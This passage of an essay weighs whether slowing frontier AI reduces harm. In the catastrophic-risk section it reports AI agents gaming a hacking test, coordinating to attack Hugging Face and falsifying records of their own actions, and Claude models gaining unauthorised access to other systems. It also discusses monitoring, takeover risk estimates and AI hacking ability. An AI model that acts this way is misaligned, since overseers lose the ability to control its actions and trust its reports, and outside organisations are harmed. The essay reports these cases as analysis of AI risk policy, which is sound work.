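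One of those subtler rules sets two minimums, for example 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and nearly all of its code. Publication is meant to spare auditors from judging whether a project is really about safety, since a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the improvement to its competitors.

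How far a company could expand service depends on how much of its computing power already serves customers. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group of forecasters, includes an example in which 19% of computing power serves customers and 64% goes on capability research. Under the proposed rule, the customers' share in that example rises to 51%.

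Suppose a firm has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them to serve customers. A 70% minimum would raise that to 70,000, so the firm could provide 2.3 times as much service with the same models. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Share serving customers under the rule | Growth in service if the share is now 19% | Growth in service if the share is now 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% (Larsen and Dean's example) | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
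| 70% (minimum for customers) | 3.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 100% (pause) | 5.3 times | 3.3 times |

These large increases amount to less than they seem because the industry is growing so fast. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If the share spent on serving customers stayed the same and service grew in line with spending, the company would serve 2.3 times as many requests in about seven months without any rule. A slowdown might even slow the growth of service in the longer run, since many investors are paying for future models and might invest less if those models were further off.

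Under the 100% rule an unused chip earns nothing, so a company would gain by selling its extra capacity at almost any price above the cost of running the chips. Low prices would help students and small businesses, but also scammers who write messages in bulk. If people used chatbots twice as much and nothing else changed, the harm from mistaken answers and the benefit from good ones would both double.

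Companies could also use the extra computing power to give better answers. People who don't pay often get a smaller model because the best one costs more to run. A company with chips to spare could give everyone its best model, which would make fewer errors of knowledge and reasoning. So a slowdown at the frontier could improve the AI that most people use. Letting a model think for longer is less certain to help, since Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often at high effort than at medium in Artificial Analysis's tests.

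In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of companies' computing power used for safeguard classifiers, the programs that check conversations for misuse, also rises from 4% to 11%. But service grows almost as fast, so the amount of checking per unit of service hardly changes.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that rules like these would need outside auditors, because a company could do forbidden research on chips that nobody was watching. The rules would also not cover most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rules would not affect a fraudster who rents chips from someone else.

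### Copies that keep spreading

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a slowdown at the leading companies would not stop others from releasing more of them. How much this matters depends on how far these models are behind the frontier, and estimates of the lag vary with what people measure:

| What was compared | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
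| Cyber capability, summer 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Epoch AI's cyber and furniture figures appear in its *Open-weight models*, and the British figure appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The last two rows may be the most informative. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, and the lag is about four months longer on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests probably overstate the ability of open-weight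 models. For unfamiliar work, a lag of six to ten months seems a better estimate than four.

AI systems of a given capability also get cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A pause would not prevent this. The AI Futures Project lists human work on making inference more efficient among the things that would continue even under its 100% rule.

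A slowdown would probably hold open-weight models back somewhat, because many of their makers learn from frontier companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but says much of China's progress comes from ideas discovered in America and from *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. It estimates that if American companies stopped completely, Chinese ones would need about a year to catch up.

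Suppose, for simplicity, that downloadable models lag the best models by six months. With no slowdown, a year from now anyone could download the equivalent of the best model available six months from now. If American companies stopped today, and Chinese companies took a year to catch up and then released their models, anyone could download the equivalent of today's best model. The halt would have kept half a year of progress out of general circulation, but not the capabilities of today's restricted models.

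That half year makes little difference to fake photographs and cloned voices, because the tools people have already downloaded are good enough. It matters more for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had taken security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A slowdown could delay a model that does this more cheaply or against better-defended software, but GLM 5.3 is already available, and its users can remove its guardrails, as with any open-weight model.

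### Repairs that can go ahead and repairs that must wait

Developers can fix many problems without a new model. In October 2025, OpenAI greatly improved GPT-5's answers to people in distress with a post-training update. If a company has to stop making its models more capable, its engineers could do more of this work, and everyday harm might fall faster than it does now.

The effect of a slowdown on these harms depends on how the rule is worded. Post-training uses computing power, and the AI Futures Project's 100% rule would bar companies from spending any on it. That rule would have blocked OpenAI's update along with the next frontier model. The group also wants companies to agree not to train on customer data. It has a good reason, since companies could otherwise have their customers generate the data for the next model, but companies also learn what their models get wrong from conversations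 with customers.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to leave room for repairs to existing systems by excluding narrow safety work and narrow product development from a limit on capability research. They admit that including both would make the limit easier to apply, and they think that wrongly counting a harmless project as capability research is a much smaller mistake than missing a real one. That makes sense for someone worried about catastrophe, but training a model to be more accurate is clearly a borderline project, so it might well end up inside the limit. The rule that is easiest to enforce against frontier development could therefore be one of the worst for people now getting bad medical advice from a chatbot.

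More post-training does not always benefit users. For example, it produced the GPT-4o update that praised almost anything. Companies that cannot compete by building more capable models might compete by making their existing models more agreeable, or by putting them into more toys, phones and customer-service lines, as Marcus feared in 2023.

Other fixes need a more capable model. Over the past year, wrong answers to Artificial Analysis' hard questions fell sharply, mostly because models' factual recall improved. A slowdown would delay the next improvement of this kind.

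The invented medical chatbot's mistakes cost its users £1 million a year. Suppose a better model would halve that cost, but a slowdown delays the model by four months. If people ask the same number of questions, the delay costs £500,000 × 4/12, or about £167,000. Even if every later improvement also arrives four months late, the total extra cost can't be more than four months of today's harm, about £333,000, because the chatbot is never more than four months behind where it would have been. Developing AI at half speed indefinitely would cost more, since each improvement would be delayed longer than the one before.

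A short delay leads to a limited number of avoidable errors. The number is larger where use is growing quickly, because more people then encounter the errors that remain. A delay can also reduce errors. If the next model is more capable but guesses more, like OpenAI's last release, its users may be no worse off for waiting.

### Time to adapt

People who favour a slowdown often say it would give society time to adapt to AI. Legislators could write rules that take effect before the systems they cover are replaced, schools could work out which uses of AI help pupils, and ordinary users could learn what the systems get wrong.

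If models changed more slowly, research on them would stay relevant for longer, a benefit people often overlook. The broadcasters' study of news answers and the Oxford study of medical advice both describe models that companies have since largely replaced. A school that wants to know whether an AI tutor helps over a full year will get its answer after the tutor has changed.

But the extra time would be short compared with how long institutions take to act. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, and the duty to mark AI-generated content took effect more than five years later. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly) by a year. That is enough time to finish a school trial, but not to pass and apply a law on the European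 timetable.

Moving computing power to customers would also put more AI systems around people, who would have to adapt to them. The models would change less often, but their use would grow faster. A teacher might prefer that to a new model every few months, but would still have to keep adapting.

### A test from 2019

OpenAI tried something like this with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and the training code.

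OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

Others had matched it before then. By the end of May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model of the same size that specialised in writing fake news. In August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own copy of the full model. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. So the delay kept a full-sized equivalent from the public for about six months.

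When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it knew that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for particular ideologies. Around the same time, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the government's website. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

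The evidence fits the view that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger better than the view that its caution worked. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and no large wave of fake text followed for about three years. The withheld model was also barely more convincing than the one before it. In a survey that OpenAI reported, readers gave text from the largest version an average of 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version it had released in August. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that producing false text was never the hard part.

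The delay did allow specialists to do some useful work. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Grover, a fake article generator, was also the best detector of its own articles, at 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the best alternative.

Almost nobody else did. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than three years after GPT-2, it surprised schools. Despite years of warning about machines that write essays, few teachers had ever used one. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. People seem to adapt to a technology mainly when they encounter it themselves, even if they have already read about it.

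GPT-2 is an imperfect test of a slowdown. OpenAI delayed releasing a model it had already built, and went on to build GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. The slowdowns people now propose would do roughly the reverse, holding back new models while leaving existing ones widely available. The evidence from schools suggests that this is better for adapting to current systems, though it gives people no practice with future ones.

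### Amodei's waiting period

The most concrete proposal from a company so far is narrower than a pause. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new, significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build the next generation of models. Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for small jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow.

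Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the point of no return, so the waits would total 6 × 14 = 84 days.

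Two attempts to model the policy found modest delays. Both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Policy | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | about 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

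The first two columns of delays come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponed pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model used for this estimate slightly understates the delay. All of these figures are very uncertain.

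The wait leaves out much that matters to people worried about bad advice and fake images. It doesn't apply to models already in use or to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and it doesn't stop a company from training its next model with the help of older ones. As Amodei words it, the wait restricts only what a company does with a new model in its own capability research, so the company could sell the model to the public on the first day.

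A stricter version would hold back release as well. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), distinguishes lags that apply only inside a company from "uniform" ones that also cover customers. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in the internal kind, because the public would get each model before the company could use it to speed up its own research. At present, outsiders often learn what a model can do only after its makers have worked with it for months. Early release would help people adapt, as the schools' experience suggests, but it would also expose them sooner to any faults in the new model.

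The waiting period therefore has almost no direct effect on everyday harm. Indirectly, it delays later models by a few weeks to a few months, along with their improvements and their new uses for deception.

### Would laws against present harms slow the frontier anyway?

Kapoor and Narayanan object that a pause does nothing about models already deployed. Some critics go further and think it is misleading to mention present harms in an argument for limiting frontier training. They also complain that campaigners slide from what current models do to what future models could do, which leads people to blame today's open-weight models for the dangers of later ones.

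The critics are right about the direct effects. The indirect effects are real, but some help and others hurt, and the helpful ones depend on details such as whether a pause allows post-training. Someone concerned only with everyday harm would not choose a limit on frontier training to address it.

Some campaigners argue that AI companies are already breaking laws, such as those on copyright and on sexual images of children, and that fully enforcing these laws would slow frontier development. Companies could not then gather the data they need or sell the results. On this view, nobody has to choose between addressing present and future harms, because the same enforcement would address both.

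Enforcement so far has not worked like that. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month, until OpenAI added an age check and clearer privacy notices. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. That equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was nearly $10 billion for the quarter, according to You. The judge in the case had also ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so under his reading, full enforcement of copyright would have required Anthropic to buy the books but allowed it to keep training.

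The campaigners could answer that these penalties were small and that much stricter enforcement would slow frontier development. It might, because revenue from customers helps pay for frontier research, and a law that made chatbots much more expensive to offer would leave companies with less to spend on new models. But companies can also raise money from investors, and they would still have their chips. A company that found it too risky to sell medical advice to the public could use those chips for training instead, which is the opposite of what the AI Futures Project wants. Laws on products would be more likely to slow frontier development if they came with a limit on research.

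Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that new AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that a company that complies with the new rules should still have to answer for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models, but would let Congress override the states on what he calls ordinary regulatory questions, such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Most of the everyday harm falls under these ordinary questions, so a bargain in which Congress limited the pace of frontier development and overrode state laws on deepfakes could leave people less protected from the systems they already use.

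## What does continued fast development risk, and how much would slowing reduce it?

Slowing AI development would have mixed and probably modest effects on everyday harm, so the case for it must rest mostly on catastrophic risk. The argument about catastrophic risk was largely theoretical until 2026, when AI companies and outside testers published direct evidence of the newest models' capabilities and of actions the models sometimes take without permission.

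### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case is the July incident at OpenAI. The company let two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' transcripts.

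On 8 July OpenAI began a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. OpenAI had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they came across traces of one another, and one of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

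One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. The investigators think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because it might help the other agents. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts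 the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

Pursuing a passing score was enough to lead the agents to coordinate an attack on another company, and nothing in this account resembles a plan to seize power. The inquiry focused on one week and left out both earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, has a calmer title, which uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures one should expect in any complex system whose parts affect each other quickly. The two descriptions are compatible. If such accidents are normal, there will be more of them, and the damage will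 depend on what the agents involved can do.

Companies other than OpenAI have also been affected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad, so such incidents seem to be rare, although its first, smaller search had missed one of the four. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own tests.

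### Breaking into networks and repairing them

Tests by the AI Security Institute show how quickly AI models' hacking ability has grown. The institute reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

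Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model hacked a network in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

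The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where the improvement was large but less complete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the institute's result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

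The same skill helps defenders, because the owner of a program can fix a flaw once someone has found it. More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws must have existed for years before anyone noticed them.

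Fixing security flaws takes longer than finding them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), but few organisations have as many staff. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That means about 4% had been fixed, though some of the reports must be recent.

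Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. At that rate, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. So the number of exploited flaws has probably about doubled, though the damage may not have.

In this case a slowdown could help defenders, because AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Maintainers could spend a few months working through the backlog, but they wouldn't have long before open-weight models caught up. The AI Security Institute found that these models were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking ability in 2025 and have narrowed the gap since.

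### Why METR thinks the present risk is low

Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In October METR published its opinion of this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

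This finding affects the comparison between catastrophic and everyday harm. A company can carry good safeguards and training methods over to its next model, but not the old model's limitations, because the point of building the next one is to remove them. The low risk in July 2026 is therefore poor evidence that fast development is safe. The finding is also a direct reason for restraint, which would preserve the limitations that were the main reason the risk was low.

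The finding also supports people who worry more about everyday harm. For the models that Anthropic had in July, bad advice and fraud were probably a greater concern than an AI catastrophe. The case for slowing down depends on later models.

The October review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. METR had much more access for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. If they do, tests of one model won't reveal much about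 the next.

### Where the estimates of takeover risk come from

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI takeover, so every estimate of it is a judgement. In an example published by the AI Futures Project, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, while rules based on assessed risk cut this to around 40% and keep the United States ahead of China. Under these rules, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk in advance, and with three frontier companies the average would be roughly 1% per company per month.

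The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example", and neither the 75% nor the reduction to 40% comes from an experiment. The group also says it is highly uncertain how fast AI will improve and how hard alignment will be. The example assumes that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years at full speed. It also assumes that assessors can estimate the risk of something that has never happened.

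If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, and each company's risk is independent of the others', the total reaches 40% after about 17 months. But a slowdown is supposed to lengthen this period. If it lasted three years at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 66%, not far below the 75% for full speed. A slowdown therefore reduces the total much only if people use the extra time to make each month a good deal safer.

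The AI Futures Project itself points out that its figure of 1% a month is high. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the AI accident could disempower or kill everyone. The group thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to keep the risk even that low.

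Other estimates are much lower. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records of predicting world events gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and specialists gave 3%. These groups answered different questions, and they did so before the events of 2026. Still, if a slowdown removed a bit less than half of the risk, as in the AI Futures Project's example, it would reduce the risk by 35 percentage points for someone who puts it at 75%, about 2 points for someone who puts it at 5%, and less than 0.2 points for someone who puts it at 0.38%.

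People who favour slowing down also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040. The 40% in the group's example applies to rules based on assessed risk, but by December the group had changed its mind, arguing that such rules are not the right way to pace development "right now" and preferring limits on the computing power companies use for research.

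There has been one small slowdown to learn from. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. In September the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The pause may well have made OpenAI's systems harder to break out of, but this finding gives no sign that it made the model better behaved. A pause of a few weeks is also weak evidence of what a year-long one could do.

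### Could slowing down make things worse?

One worry about a pause is *compute overhang*, the computing power that builds up while companies are barred from using it for training. If the amount a company could use for training grows fourfold a year, the first model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have built intermediate models and had a chance to discover their faults. The AI Futures Project notes that companies might also spend a pause generating data for later training.

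The usual reply to concerns about overhang is that a regulator can lift the limit in stages, allowing a fourfold increase first and the rest a year later. Even a sudden jump would leave AI roughly where it would have been without the pause, and slowing development causes less overhang than pausing it because development never stops. These are good replies if the regulator keeps its authority after the pause, when companies would be most eager to catch up. A rule that moves chips from training to serving customers makes this harder, because companies keep buying chips and could switch them all back to training on the day the pause ends.

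**China.** Politicians' most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. The American lead is only months long, so a longer American slowdown could erase it, even though Chinese companies would also progress more slowly without new American models to learn from.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues that the race may not be the prisoner's dilemma people often call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, your country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, but only 10% if neither rushes. The table combines his probabilities with invented values: 100 for a world led by your country, 50 for one led by the rival, 75 for a shared one and 0 for extinction. If both countries rush, each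 has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 35 | 50 |
| Your country goes slowly | 20 | 67.5 |

Your country should rush if the rival rushes and go slowly if the rival goes slowly. Each side could therefore keep an agreement out of self-interest, provided it trusted the other to do the same. But this result depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the shared world scores only 50, going slowly together is worth 45, and rushing is better whatever the rival does. Carlsmith also accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might rush regardless.

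Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei, who also worries about losing the race, rejects a pause.

**Concentration of power.** One of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint is that whoever enforces an international limit may gain control over the most powerful technology in the world. On a smaller scale, the AI Futures Project concedes that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder with one limit on computing power for everyone. But a race can also concentrate power, because if AI starts improving itself rapidly, the company or country that gets there first might gain a lead that nobody can close.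 Carlsmith thinks it is far from obvious whether some kinds of restraint would increase or reduce this danger.

A slowdown could leave safety researchers studying models too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project raises a similar concern about its own proposals. A fixed limit on research computing adds most of its extra time early, while AI is still fairly weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when the risk is higher and AI could do more of the safety work itself.

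The July incident weakens this objection because it supports Amodei's view that current models already misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. No one knows whether a remedy that works on these agents would also work on much more capable ones.

Carlsmith takes all these drawbacks seriously but still thinks governments should build the ability to slow AI down, in case stronger evidence shows they need it. He points out that some opponents accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if AI development slows, and he says their plan in those scenarios amounts to dying. He also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and promote restraint almost exclusively.

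### Resilience instead of restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the fullest case against relying on restraint. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, as they have of other tools, and can do so without drastic policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to take decades to come into widespread use, as electricity did when factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off. Institutions would then have time to notice problems and respond. Companies would also have good reasons not to give important jobs to systems that hadn't proved reliable in smaller ones. More and more human work would consist of supervising AI.

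On misuse, they argue that a model often can't tell whether it is helping someone do harm. An email asking for a payment may be an honest invoice or a fraud, and the text alone doesn't show which. The main defences therefore belong outside the model, in email filters, bank checks and well-maintained software.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restraint leaves society fragile. As powerful models got cheaper to build, enforcement would have to become more intrusive, and one leak could expose a society that had prepared no other defence. Meanwhile, a few companies or governments would hold a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence will have made things much worse.

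*Resilience* is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Software makers can increase it by fixing flaws faster, companies by reporting accidents, and governments by protecting whistleblowers. These measures are worth having whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, which is a major advantage over a policy that depends on a forecast.

Part of the Hugging Face story supports this view. The company, the victim of an American AI, had to defend itself with Chinese models because limits on access kept it from using OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models, as Platformer reports. Frustration over this led the chipmaker Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools.

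Other parts fit the view less well. The agents did their damage during a company's own testing, before any slow process of adoption could begin, and they used access that nobody had decided to give them. Resilience also works best against harms that people survive and learn from, which a permanent loss of control would not be. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this assumes superintelligence, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. But they say their essay describes the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. Someone can agree with them about the median and still want to restrain development because of the worst case. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, argues that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI could be more transformative than any earlier technology.

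Their position has moved somewhat in 2026. In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, given the week of the break-in but before OpenAI had disclosed it, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, since Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect exactly that. Narayanan added that people should take the possibility seriously.

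Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the latest statement of the view in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work when both alignment and secrecy fail. They call resilience the most neglected of these. They accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

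Kapoor and colleagues remain doubtful that AI is close to automating AI research. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. That test predates GPT-6 Astra, and METR's November review, which drew on Anthropic's private data, is less reassuring. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

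The two camps now disagree less than they did in 2023. Both think that extra time is useful and that rapid self-improvement would change the situation. They still disagree about how likely rapid self-improvement is, and about whether to restrain AI before they know. In cybersecurity, at least, the two policies could help each other. A slowdown would give maintainers time to work through their backlog, but this would help only if someone also paid for the repairs.

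## What does delay cost people alive today?

A slowdown harms people even if nobody misuses the weaker systems that stay in service, because people go without some cures, income and safety that better AI would have brought sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could eventually prevent even a small share of those deaths, each year of delay could mean many more people die.

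*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest account of what people alive today lose through delay. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the dangers of AI seriously, so his new paper shocked some of his admirers.

### The surgery comparison

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient with advanced heart disease who refuses surgery will die of the disease. Without a drastic advance in medicine, everyone now alive is in roughly the patient's position, and most have a few decades left.

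Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* stance. An *impersonal* stance also counts everyone who might be born later, which makes extinction a far greater loss. Most earlier work on the trade-off, including economists' models of growth and extinction risk, used the impersonal stance.

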